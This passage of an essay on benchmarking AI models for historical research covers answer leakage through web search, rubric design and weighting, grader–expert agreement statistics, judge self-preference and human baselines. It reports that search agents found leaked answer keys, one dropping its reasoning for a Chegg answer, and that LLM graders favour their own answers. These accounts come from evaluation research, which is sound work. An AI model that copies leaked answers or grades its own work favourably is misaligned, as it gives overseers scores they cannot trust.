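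The ranking of the models also changed. DeepSeek V3.2 was last of the eleven on BrowseComp but sixth on the new questions. The ranking on the new questions is a better guide for anyone choosing a model to search a newly opened archive.

### Finding the answer key online

A model that can search the open web may find the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for this on medical quizzes in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened a page that contained both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

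The leak hardly affected the model's score, which was 99% with search and 97% without, because the model already knew nearly all the answers. The same leak would distort the score far more on a research-level task that the model couldn't otherwise do.

Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model whose searches the researchers could follow step by step, found leaked answers to about a quarter of its MedMCQA questions. It scored 87.3% overall with search and 72.5% without it. On the questions where the researchers detected no leak, it scored about 85%, as calculated from the published figures. Most of its gain from searching therefore seems legitimate, though the detection method misses some leaks.

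Blocking a list of well-known sites is not enough. In one case, Tongyi found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and abandoned its own line of reasoning. A blocklist that covers only the sites where researchers share datasets would miss that page, along with many forums and exam-preparation sites. A blocklist can also be too broad, since a page on a listed site may not contain the answer.

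A closed archive can also leak answers. Valyu, a research tool that seems to search curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical articles, returned no answers to the MedQA questions. But on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts, Wang and colleagues found leaks for 78% of questions. A test based on systematic reviews would have the same problem if the archive included the published reviews.

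Deciding what to remove is harder in history. The tester has to remove any page with the test question and its rubric, but a monograph that reaches the same conclusion as the answer key is exactly what a historian ought to read. The tester should keep the monograph if the task is to assess the scholarship, but remove it for both the model and the human participants if the task is to draw a conclusion from the original documents.

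### Keeping a test uncontaminated

Each way of keeping answers from a model also makes it harder for outsiders to check the results.

| Method | Why it helps | Cost to outside checking |
|---|---|---|
| Unpublished or newly digitised sources | The model is unlikely to have read them | Others need access to the originals, and publishing them ends the protection |
| Private questions | Nobody can post the answers online | Others have to trust the tester's questions, answer key and marking |
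| Dated releases | The facts are newer than the model's training data | Each set goes stale, and scores on different sets are hard to compare |
| Blocked pages or a closed archive | The model can't open the answers | Others need the same archive or list, and live search results change |

Unpublished sources suit history particularly well because archives hold so much that nobody has digitised. But they only keep a model from answering from memory until someone publishes them. Humphries's post gives both the sugar entry and its solution, so a model trained on it could now recall the answer. A model may also know the answer from other sources if an unpublished document describes a famous event.

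Humphries and Leddy have used their 50 documents for two years. They chose documents that models had probably not seen, but acknowledge that they "can't be sure". Testing a commercial model on private questions usually means sending them to the company that runs it, so the tester also needs an agreement that the company won't keep the questions or train on them.

The University of Basel's research support unit, by contrast, publishes the documents, procedures and measures for its humanities tests so that other scholars can challenge them (Hindermann, Kasper et al., 2026, *From Experiments to Epistemic Practice*). This openness is valuable in a field where experts may dispute the answer key, but it also lets the test material into future training data. ProHist-Bench is public too, so anyone who repeats it with web search has to stop the model from finding the benchmark itself.

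Dated releases offer a partial solution. A tester could write 200 questions about newly opened records, use half of them this year, and then publish that half with the answers, all the models' replies and the full search logs. Outside historians could check the published half for mistakes, while the other half stayed private for next year. If both halves draw on the same records and are equally hard, a new model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them.

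## Writing a rubric that rewards reasoning

Most of the newer tests grade a model's written answers with a rubric, a tool teachers used long before AI researchers did. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes rubrics as a way to turn unstated judgements of quality into explicit criteria that graders can check separately.

If most of a rubric's points are for facts, the model that recalls the most facts will usually score highest, even when the question calls for careful reasoning.

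### Turning a skill into criteria

In one version of the invented case of the burned mill, the captain's letter clears the soldiers, but a neighbour's diary mentions one of them with a torch, seen from a distance in the dark. The model has to write a paragraph on the most likely cause of the fire.

"Weighs the evidence well" would be a poor criterion, because two graders could easily disagree about whether an answer met it. The rubric's writer has to work out what a historian who weighed the evidence well would actually put on the page. A first draft might look like this:

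| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Reports the captain's claim that the mill was already burning | 2 |
| Reports that the neighbour saw a soldier with a torch | 2 |
| Points out that the captain had a reason to clear the soldiers | 4 |
| Points out that the neighbour was some way off in the dark | 3 |
| Gives the diary more weight than the letter | 4 |
| Leaves the cause of the fire open | 5 |
| Attributes to a document something it does not contain | −5 |

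According to the guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), each criterion should test one thing and contain everything the grader needs. "Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is a good criterion, but "mentions the capital of Canada" is a bad one because the grader has to supply the answer. This advice is sound but easier to follow for facts than for reasoning, which often lies in the connection between two statements. An answer could mention the captain's motive without using it to judge the letter, so at least one criterion has to test that connection.

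Rubric writers can set the points in several ways. For *Xpertbench* (2026), a set of expert-level tasks, experts label each criterion essential, important or optional and give it a numerical weight, and a second expert reviews both. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) instead derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time, partly because earlier research found that direct ratings of texts can be inconsistent. Historians could compare criteria this way too. If they say that the captain's motive matters twice as much as the darkness, and the darkness twice as much as the torch, then the motive should matter four times as much as the torch. If they then say that the motive and the torch matter equally, they need to revise one of their answers.

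In PRBench, the benchmark of professional advice, experts could give a criterion anything from −10 to 10 points, excluding zero, with negative points for things a good answer should not contain. Akyürek and colleagues then had an independent expert review each finished rubric, and the experts agreed on the validity of 93.9% of the criteria. This suggests that the listed criteria are mostly sound, but reviewers who approve criteria one by one can easily miss that something is absent or that the criteria rewarding facts carry too many points in total.

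### Trying the rubric on good and bad answers

The best way to find such faults is to mark answers whose quality is already clear. Marking four invented answers reveals two problems with the draft rubric for the mill.

| Answer | First draft | Revised rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Covers both documents and their weaknesses, trusts the diary slightly more, and explains why the cause is uncertain | 20 | 20 |
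| Does the same, but suggests that both accounts are true because a soldier may have lit a torch after the fire started | 16 | 20 |
| Reports both claims, says the captain was protecting the soldiers, and concludes that they certainly burned the mill | 12 | 8 |
| "All sources are biased, so we cannot know what happened" | 5 | 0 |

The last answer earns five points for leaving the cause open, although it would fit any fire. The second answer may be the best of the four, but it loses four points for an idea that the rubric's writer didn't think of.

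The revised rubric awards five points for explaining, from these two documents, why the cause is uncertain. The model can earn the points for weighing the documents either by explaining why one deserves more trust or by showing how both could be true. A new penalty deducts four points for presenting a guess as an established fact. An overconfident answer also misses the five points for explaining the uncertainty, so it loses nine in total. That is a lot, but the task is mainly meant to test whether a model's claims go beyond its evidence.

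*Rubricon* (2026) automates part of this process. It drafts five rubrics for each task and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds missing criteria and removes any that a weak or evasive answer, like the complaint about bias, can satisfy. But a strong model usually knows more and reasons better, so criteria that test only recall may also separate the two. To check that a rubric rewards reasoning, its writer needs sample answers that contain the same facts and differ only in how they use them.

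*KWBench* (2026), a test of whether models notice the real problem in a piece of professional work, specifies in advance how sample answers should score. For example, an answer that only restates the task should fail most of the mandatory criteria.

Testing a rubric on real models can also lead its writers to make it harder than the work requires. The guidelines in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* suggest that a model should fail about half of a rubric's criteria. This helps distinguish between models, but a score near 50% may then reflect the rubric's design more than the model's ability. Historians should check that they would expect a colleague to meet each criterion added after such testing.

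### ProHist-Bench's scoring formula

ProHist-Bench, the test on China's imperial examinations, has the most detailed rubrics of the history benchmarks. Gao and colleagues calculate an answer's Rubric Score (RS) as follows:

RS = max(0, (Σ *I*<sub>b</sub>*w*<sub>b</sub> + Σ *I*<sub>p</sub>*w*<sub>p</sub>) / Σ *w*<sub>b</sub>)

Here *b* stands for a bonus criterion and *p* for a penalty. *I* is 1 if the language-model grader marks the criterion as applying to the answer, and 0 if not. *w* is the number of points, which is negative for penalties. The top of the fraction is the points earned minus the points lost, and the bottom is the most an answer could earn. Taking the maximum of this fraction and zero prevents negative scores. The published scores are multiplied by 100.

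Suppose a question's rubric awards 2 points for a definition, 3 for each of five facts, 4 for each of two pieces of reasoning from evidence, and 5 for academic style, for a total of 30. An answer with the definition, three of the facts, one piece of reasoning and good style earns 20. If it also gets a date wrong when converting from a Chinese reign year, it loses 3 points and scores 17/30, or about 57%.

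The penalty for inventing a source is oddly small. A model loses 5 points, which it can more than make up by stating two correct facts. The penalty also matters less when the rubric is longer. Rubrics average 18 criteria for questions about terms and 36 for reasoning questions. At about three points per criterion, the penalty is about 9% of the marks on a typical term question but less than 5% on a reasoning question, where evidence matters more.

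In the policy essays, by contrast, an answer loses 60 points for using a forbidden word, such as an emperor's name. Gao and colleagues justify this by noting that a real candidate could have been disqualified. By the same logic, a historian who invents a source should lose far more than 5 points. None of the six general penalties covers claiming more than the evidence supports.

### Where ProHist-Bench's points go

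Gao and colleagues say that they gave more points to advanced skills than to basic ones. We can check how much effect this has by multiplying the number of criteria for each skill by the points each is worth. The table shows these totals for the first three task types, excluding the policy essays and assuming that every criterion carries its listed points.

| Skill | Criteria | Points each | Total | Share |
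|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept definition | 1,002 | 2 | 2,004 | 6.4% |
| Fact organisation | 6,452 | 3 | 19,356 | 61.6% |
| Historical comparison | 173 | 3 | 519 | 1.7% |
| Evidentiary reasoning | 732 | 4 | 2,928 | 9.3% |
| Comprehensive evaluation | 315 | 1 | 315 | 1.0% |
| Viewpoint integration | 97 | 5 | 485 | 1.5% |
| Academic expression | 1,167 | 5 | 5,835 | 18.6% |

About 68% of the points go to definitions and facts, 18.6% to academic style, and only 13.5% to comparison, evidence, evaluation and rival views combined. Those four skills would get 13.3% if every criterion were worth one point, so the weights barely raise their share. The rubric has too many factual criteria, and a criterion for style is worth more than one for evidentiary reasoning.

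The count of 1,167 criteria for academic expression may be wrong. All 18 models' published success rates in that category are multiples of one eleventh (0.09, 0.18, 0.27 and so on), which would be very unlikely with 1,167 criteria but is expected with 11. Perhaps most of the 1,167 are penalties. If only 11 carry positive points and the other counts are right, definitions and facts get 83% of the points and the four reasoning skills get 17%.

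Two invented answers show why the balance between facts and reasoning matters. Answer A has many facts but little argument, while answer B has half as many facts and uses them well.

| | Fact points earned | Reasoning points earned | Style points earned | Score with ProHist-Bench's weights | Score with weights of 30, 55 and 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 60% | 10% | 50% | 51 | 31 |
| Answer B | 30% | 60% | 50% | 38 | 49.5 |

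With ProHist-Bench's weights, A's score is 0.679 × 60 + 0.135 × 10 + 0.186 × 50, or about 51, and A wins by more than 13 points. If facts get 30% of the points, reasoning 55% and style 15%, B wins by 18.5. A is 30 percentage points ahead on facts and B is 50 ahead on reasoning, so B wins whenever reasoning is worth more than 60% as much as facts, compared with 20% in ProHist-Bench.

The second set of weights isn't automatically better. A historian who gets most of the facts wrong can't be trusted, however good the argument sounds. A closed-book test of institutional history may reasonably give most of its points for facts, but its designers shouldn't present it as mainly a measure of reasoning. When a task supplies the documents, reporting their contents should earn few points. Test designers can also publish separate scores for facts and reasoning, so readers can apply their own weights.

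The weights also do not explain why models scored so low on ProHist-Bench. Because most models did at least as well on the criteria for evidentiary reasoning as on those for facts, changing the balance makes little difference. Using the published success rates and ignoring penalties, I estimate

 that Gemini 3 Pro would score about 26 with either set of weights, and that Qwen3-235B would rise only from 31 to 34.

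### Criteria that the prompt doesn't mention

A model can also lose points because it doesn't know what the rubric covers. On ProHist-Bench, the what-why-when prompt, which also told models to set out rival views where scholars disagree, raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 12.99 to 26.01. Of the 17 models that gave usable answers, 16 improved with the prompt, and the average score rose from 17.8 to 23.3.

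The choice of prompt affected whether Gemini 3 Pro looked better at recalling facts or at reasoning. With a prompt to answer as a senior historian and point out scholarly controversies, it scored 29 on factual questions and 40 on reasoning questions. With the what-why-when prompt, it scored 31 on factual questions and 26 on reasoning questions.

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) considers it a fault for a rubric to require things the prompt didn't request. It also warns against deducting points for reasonable caveats. Such deductions would be especially harmful in a test of evidentiary reasoning.

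But some unstated criteria are fair. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark of long research reports, includes criteria that a well-informed person would expect a report to meet even if nobody asked. KWBench leaves the main problem unstated because it tests whether a model identifies it unprompted. Wineburg's historians checked who had written each document without being told to.

One way to decide what a rubric can fairly expect of a model is to give several experts the same prompt. If most of them check who wrote a letter, the rubric can require that check. If they write two paragraphs when the rubric has 36 criteria, the prompt needs to ask for more detail.

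### Essays that argue the wrong side

The Polish *Matura* illustrates a different fault. Some of its essay topics ask students to respond to a claim, for example that wars with Turkey contributed most to Poland's decline in the seventeenth century. Trzoss and colleagues think this claim is false, so they expected a good essay to reject it or agree with it only in part.

Their published percentages imply that models fully agreed with such claims in 19 of 72 essays. Essays that argued the wrong side averaged 14.68 points out of 15, and those that argued the right side averaged 14.69. GPT-5.4 took the wrong side in six of its nine essays on these topics but averaged about 14.9 across all its essays. GPT-4o took the wrong side in only two of nine and had the lowest average, 13.5. Trzoss and colleagues conclude that the marking scheme is "nearly insensitive" to which side an essay argues.

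This may be partly deliberate. In its guidance, OKE Warszawa, the regional examination board in Warsaw, describes argumentation as proving a thesis, opinion or position, and requires the argument to fit the time and place set by the topic. On that view, a student can earn full marks by defending a mistaken position well. Historians could also disagree about how much damage the Turkish wars did.

Even so, an essay that blames Turkey should have to explain why other causes, such as the Swedish invasion of the 1650s, mattered less. A rubric could give four points for presenting the strongest evidence against the essay's conclusion and four for answering it. A student could then argue either side and earn full marks, but not without addressing the invasion. Examiners could test the rubric by marking two equally fluent essays with the same conclusion, only one of which deals with the invasion.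 If both get the same mark, the rubric needs more work.

### Whether an interpretation can be scored

Some humanities scholars object to the whole approach. In *Computational hermeneutics*, Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks usually assume good answers converge, but interpretations don't. In their view, a text's meaning depends on its context and reader, several readings can be valid at once, and some ambiguity is worth keeping. They compare marking such work right or wrong to asking whether Andy Warhol's soup cans criticise consumerism or celebrate it. They propose evaluations that run over several exchanges, involve people, and take account of the cultural setting.

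Even a question with a fixed answer can depend on an interpretation. Frog in Well's *Want to AI proof your degree?* (2026), a post on a history blog, discusses a HiST-LLM question about whether "mutilation" was part of cults and rituals in Japan between 1568 and 1603. The keyed answer is "present", because Japanese forces collected so many ears during a campaign against Korean and Chinese troops that they built a mound from them. The post's author doubts that this counts as religious ritual. The answer depends on a definition of "ritual" that someone chose long before any model took the test. Kwok (2026), in *Benchmarking and the Construction of Entities in the Humanities*, makes the similar point that benchmarks in this field begin with a choice of what to measure.

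Frog in a Well also objects that ProHist-Bench uses exam questions, which are only a proxy for doing history. The imperial examinations had the same weakness. Candidates could study published model essays and seem to understand the classics without understanding them.

ProHist-Bench partly avoids the problem of rival interpretations by excluding the most contested questions. This makes the marks more consistent, but the excluded questions probably included some of the best tests of interpretive synthesis. The reference answers still list several views on unsettled issues, but only about 1% of the criteria on the first three task types assess whether an answer integrates viewpoints.

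Scholars can reject an interpretation and still recognise that it is well supported. *From annotation to reasoning* (Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with Karen Blixen's story "The Supper at Elsinore", whose narrator compares an old woman's arrival in Copenhagen to entering the "new Jerusalem". One reader might connect the phrase to her approaching death, and another might see gentle comedy in her inspecting heaven as practically as she inspects the city. Both have to explain how the biblical image fits the details of the story.

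Hershcovich and colleagues suggest judging separately whether an answer contains errors, how well its evidence supports its interpretation, and how plausible experts find that interpretation. An answer can then earn points on the first two even when experts disagree about the third.

Joseph Warren's letter, which two of Wineburg's historians read differently, would suit this kind of marking. A rubric could give points for quoting the words a reading relies on, explaining how Warren's situation supports it, and addressing whatever doesn't fit it. The historian who saw an appeal to the other colonies would have to explain why Warren sent it to London. The one who thought Warren was trying to win over the English would have to explain why he accused their government of demanding "a submission to slavery". Both could earn full marks. Darrel, the student who thought Warren was secretly planning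 for independence, would lose points for relying on a declaration that came a year later.

In *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, Jing (2026) imagines a historical report whose citations are all genuine and whose structure passes every check, but whose main causal claim repeats another scholar's book and doesn't address the evidence against it in the original sources. A criterion for contrary evidence would catch the omission, but a grader would have to know the book to recognise the borrowing. Jing accepts that such checks are useful, but argues that passing them isn't enough to show that an interpretation has been established.

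Follow-up questions can help show whether a model has reasons for its reading. In one trial, the grader could point to a passage that counts against the reading, and in another, say only that the reading is wrong. The model should revise its reading in response to the passage but not the bare assertion. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that a model can learn to sound cautious while making unsupported claims, or become so agreeable that it drops a sound reading whenever someone challenges it.

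They also acknowledge that their main idea needs testing. Historians who prefer different readings of Warren's letter may give very different marks for how well each reading is supported. In that case, a model's score would depend heavily on which historian marked it.

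## Checking that the grader agrees with experts

Before test designers hand marking to a model, they need to know how much two historians' marks for the same answer would differ. Most use a model because expert marking takes so long. ProHist-Bench has 10,891 criteria, so marking 18 models' answers takes about 196,000 yes-or-no decisions. At 20 seconds each, that is about 1,100 hours of a historian's time, and Gao and colleagues ran the test with five different prompts. Twenty seconds is also a low estimate, since the people who marked short answers for Chandak and colleagues spent over a minute on each and only had to compare it with a reference answer.

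Some medical benchmarks have had experts mark answers on this scale. For *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark, two groups of physicians, one of 90 and one of 45, each made 82,500 decisions about the same 11 models' answers. Few projects can recruit 135 doctors, and experts would also have to mark every new model's answers. A model grader avoids that work, but its marks are useful only if they largely agree with the experts'.

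### Having experts mark a sample twice

To check that the grader agrees with experts, at least two experts should independently mark the same sample of answers. For example, in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians who had not helped write the rubrics marked 159 answers without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. Their majority verdict on each criterion was the reference for judging the grader.

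Experts often disagree even about specific criteria. When OpenAI had physicians mark replies for HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, they disagreed about whether a reply met a given criterion in 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) attributes only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts to differences in strictness between physicians, so replacing the harshest and most lenient markers would hardly reduce disagreement.

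Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation left out facts that someone could have supplied, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the medicine itself was uncertain, they disagreed on 13.4%. The last figure is mildly encouraging for history, since it suggests that experts can agree on how good an answer is even when the question is unsettled. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and judging whether a reply suits a patient may be easier than judging an interpretation of Joseph Warren's letter.

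### Figures that mislead

Researchers often report the correlation between a grader's scores and the experts'. Suppose historians give four answers 20, 35, 50 and 65 points, and a grader gives them 30, 45, 60 and 75. The grader ranks the answers correctly but scores each one ten points too high. The correlation is still 1, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Comparing the grader's scores with hand-marked scores for human experts would make the models look ten points better than they are.

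The percentage of verdicts on which grader and expert agree has a different weakness, because it can be high even if the grader ignores the answers. If answers meet a quarter of the criteria, a grader that marks every criterion "not met" agrees with the experts 75% of the time. Such a low rate is realistic, since no model met more than 26% of ProHist-Bench's criteria for organising facts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

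κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if the grader gave the same numbers of "met" and "not met" verdicts at random. For the grader that always says "not met", *p*<sub>e</sub> is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. That equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero. A grader that matched the experts every time would have a kappa of 1.

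Medical benchmarks often use another measure, macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The F1 for "met" is twice the number of criteria that both the grader and the expert call met, divided by the sum of the number the expert calls met and the number the grader calls met. The F1 for "not met" is calculated the same way. The table shows all these measures for three invented graders on 100 equally weighted criteria, 25 of which experts say are met.

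| Grader | Agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 | Criteria marked "met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "not met" | 75% | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Passes 20 of the 25, and 10 others wrongly | 85% | 0.63 | 0.81 | 30 |
| Passes 15 of the 25, and 5 others wrongly | 85% | 0.57 | 0.78 | 20 |

The useless grader still gets a macro-F1 of 0.43, so a macro-F1 of 0.6 is weaker than it sounds. The other two graders agree with experts equally often and have similar kappas, but one raises the final score by five points and the other lowers it by five. A good check therefore reports the average error in the final score as well as a chance-corrected measure of agreement.

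### Three checks compared

Gao and colleagues chose a grader for ProHist-Bench by having historians and six candidate models mark 50 sampled answers, criterion by criterion. DeepSeek-R1 agreed most closely with the historians, with an average correlation of 0.77 across individual criteria and total scores. If the correlation for total scores alone were 0.77, the grader's scores would account for about 59% of the variation in the historians' scores (0.77² ≈ 0.59).

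The correlation on individual criteria is informative because a grader can't achieve a high correlation by always giving the same verdict. The correlation on total scores would miss a constant ten-point error. The check also didn't compare the historians with each other. If two historians' marks correlate at 0.78, DeepSeek-R1 grades about as well as a historian, but if they correlate at 0.95, it grades much worse. Measuring this doesn't take a huge sample. For *LiveMedBench* (2026), two physicians and the grader marked 50 cases, and the physicians' agreement with each other served as the baseline.

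HealthBench's check was much larger. According to Borgohain and Mariathas, 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts, and the grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against them. The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would have scored about 0.44. Physicians' macro-F1 with each other ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the conversation's theme, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

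HealthBench's evidence is stronger than ProHist-Bench's, but it covers only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations. Most of HealthBench's criteria apply to a single conversation, and a grader could be worse at judging those.

In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench conversations and their rubrics for Japan, and had two physicians mark a reply to each. The physicians agreed on 75.6% of the criteria they both marked, with a kappa of 0.51. A group that included physicians then settled the disagreements. Nine grader set-ups had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85 against the settled verdicts, while the two physicians' F1 with each other was 0.76.

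Comparing a grader with a panel, but an expert with another single expert, makes the grader look better than it is, so these results don't show that the models mark better than physicians. Suppose each physician gives the settled verdict 86% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians would then both be right on 74% of criteria and both wrong on 2%, so they would agree on 76%, which is almost exactly the observed rate. On that assumption, each physician matches the settled verdicts about as well as the best grader does.

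The scores for whole replies were less accurate than you would expect from the F1 scores. Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 5.5 had almost identical F1 scores (0.851 and 0.850), but their scores for a reply were off by an average of 14 and 19 points out of 100. GPT-6.1 Sol's were off by an average of 26. Errors this large may partly cancel out over many replies, but they make the score for any one reply unreliable. The main grader, Qwen3.8-27B, also changed its verdict 7.3% of the time when it re-marked a reply against the same criterion.

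None of these measures shows that the criteria themselves are right. One HealthBench conversation about chest pain came from Brazil, and its rubric required Brazilian emergency numbers. When the conversation was machine-translated into Japanese, none of 54 replies from 18 models met that criterion. The grader had applied the criterion correctly, but the criterion was wrong for Japan. After physicians changed it to require Japan's emergency number, 48 replies met it.

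### Graders that favour their own answers

ProHist-Bench used DeepSeek-R1 to grade answers, even though one version of that model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, was among the models tested. That version scored 26.87 in the summary results, 0.14 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. A grading bias slightly larger than that gap in DeepSeek's favour would be enough to put the two in the wrong order.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tests for this bias with criteria that a program can check. Twelve models judged whether pieces of code would pass certain tests, and the paper compares their verdicts with what the code did. It then divides the rate at which a grader wrongly passes its own failed answers by the rate at which it wrongly passes those of unrelated models. For example, a grader that wrongly passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of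 unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

Eight of the twelve graders had ratios clearly above 1, and the other four showed no clear bias. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, but its verdicts were right 97% of the time, so both of the error rates being compared were low. Part of the ratio arose because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only code of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio fell but mostly stayed above 7.

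On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about four points more than expected from its general strictness, and the small model Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 more. The Llama models did not favour themselves. These figures are less certain because the reference was a majority vote of five other graders instead of physicians' verdicts. The bias was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on those about accuracy, so it may also be stronger on a criterion such as "academic expression" than on one that checks a date.

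More recent models also favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising clinicians and then rank all eight answers to each question. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. The difference was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen3.8-27B.

Simpler measures would have been misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above a competitor's 99.4% of the time, but the other models also ranked its answers highest. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower marks than the other models did, yet ranked them 2.22 places higher than they did, presumably because it marked the other models' answers even more harshly.

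Hiding the models' names is not enough to prevent the bias, which appeared in the main experiment even though the names were hidden. Revealing them slightly reduced it. The models may be responding to a familiar style or to their own idea of a good answer. Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so a model may also have sometimes been right about its own answer when the other seven were wrong.

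Historians could show whether DeepSeek-R1, the grader for ProHist-Bench, favors its own answers by marking answers from it and from unrelated models without knowing which model wrote each. Suppose the historians give DeepSeek-R1's answers an average of 24 and the grader gives them 29, while the historians give the other models' answers 20 and the grader gives them 22. The grader scores its own answers five points too high and the others two points too high, so its bias toward its own answers is three points.

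A sample of 50 answers is too small for this test. If the grader's error has a standard deviation of ten points, historians would need to mark about 90 answers from DeepSeek-R1 and 90 from other models to distinguish a three-point bias from chance. The sample must also include answers from several models. All 159 answers in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so its check, though careful, could not show whether the grader favoured some models over others.

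The simplest precaution is to use a grader from a model family that isn't being tested. Nananukul and Kejriwal, for example, used a Claude model as their grader and tested no Claude models. Designers who want to test every major family can use a panel of graders from different developers. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel's majority vote reduced the bias but did not remove it. Dropping criteria that graders disagreed on also helped, but in a history test this could remove the criteria that require the most judgement.

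### Length and style

Graders also tend to prefer long answers. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rise of 1.31 places out of eight. Some of that rise may be deserved, since a longer answer can cover more. But they also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers paired long medical answers with unrelated questions, and the answers still got high scores they couldn't have deserved.

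To check whether a grader rewards length, test designers can pad some answers with repetition and irrelevant background, which should not raise the scores. A rubric limits the problem when each criterion names a specific fact, because padding won't supply that fact. It helps less with criteria such as "explains why the evidence is uncertain", which a long, vague answer may seem to meet.

*Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that rewriting all the answers in one style before marking them can reduce a grader's preference for its own answers. It also found that reasoning models have this preference, so letting a grader think for longer does not reliably remove it. In history, however, changing "the captain claims" to "the captain reports" during rewriting could remove the doubt that earned the point, so historians should compare some of the rewritten answers with the originals.

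Graders make fewer mistakes when they are given a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues had DeepSeek V3 mark answers to mathematics problems and measured its agreement with the correct marks using Scott's pi, a statistic similar to kappa. Agreement was 0.98 with a reference answer and 0.72 without one. When strong graders marked science and general-knowledge questions without a reference, over 80% of their mistakes were accepting wrong answers. A historian's reference answer may help in the same way, but it could also lead a grader to penalise a sound interpretation that the historian didn't think of.

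### When experts should mark by hand

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* used an explicit rule for accepting its grader. The grader's macro-F1 had to reach the lower quartile of the physicians' own scores, or its 95% confidence interval had to include the physicians' average. Stating a standard is a good idea, but the second option is easier to meet with a small sample, because the interval is wider. If the physicians average 0.80 and two graders both score below the lower quartile, a grader with 0.70 ± 0.12 passes because its interval includes 0.80, while a better grader with 0.76 ± 0.02 fails.

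A stricter rule would require experts to mark each type of criterion by hand unless a large enough sample shows that the grader agrees with them nearly as well as they agree with each other. The designers should decide beforehand what "nearly" means, for example a kappa no more than 0.05 lower. They should apply the rule separately to facts, reasoning and style, because otherwise a grader that is excellent at checking dates could pass even if it judges reasoning poorly.

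Experts should also mark answers by hand when the grader's bias could account for the whole difference between two scores. This is worth the effort for a five-point gap between a model and a historian, but it is more sensible to call a 0.14-point gap, like the one between DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 3 Pro, a tie.

If the experts can't agree with each other, hand marking doesn't solve the problem, and they should rewrite the criterion or publish each expert's marks separately. In the invented case of the burned mill, a model could probably be trusted to check whether an answer mentions the neighbour's sighting of a torch. Historians should judge whether the answer gives a good reason to believe the neighbour over the captain, at least until a grader has matched them on similar questions.

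## Comparing with human experts and stating the uncertainty

A model's score on a new test is easier to interpret alongside a human baseline, which is the score of specified groups of people on the same test under stated conditions. If a model passes 10% of the tasks in a test of archival research and working historians pass 60% under the same conditions, the model is far behind them. If the historians pass 12%, the model may be nearly as good as they are, and the tasks may be badly worded or badly marked. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the US, the UK and the EU, also uses a 10% score to explain the value of a human baseline in its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). It adds that the baseline itself should be statistically robust.

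Most benchmarks have no such baseline. Bean and colleagues found a comparison with people in only 32.4% of the articles they reviewed. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Steed and Bergman list missing baselines among the open problems in testing AI. Many existing baselines are also weak. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a 2025 review found small samples, samples of whoever was easiest to recruit, different questions for people and models, and results with no margin of error.

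### Choosing the specialists

Who belongs in a baseline depends on what the tester wants to claim. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. That suits their purpose of measuring general abilities such as memory and attention. The same sample would be a poor baseline for historical research, because a model could beat nearly every adult in it and still be useless to a historian.

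For a test on documents from the American Revolution, a tester could recruit historians of that period, historians of other periods, and doctoral students. Wineburg's experiment on Lexington used a similar mix of specialists. If everyone gets the same documents and the historians of other periods do about as well as those who study the Revolution, the test depends little on knowledge of the period. If they do much worse, a model's low score could also come from missing background knowledge. Nobody who wrote the tasks or the rubric should take part.

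Historians' scores vary, so a baseline from a handful of them is imprecise. The table uses an assumed standard deviation of 12 points for individual scores, meaning that about two-thirds of historians score within 12 points of the average.

| Number of historians | 95% margin on their average score |
|---|---|
| 5 | ±15 points |
| 10 | ±9 points |
| 20 | ±6 points |
| 40 | ±4 points |

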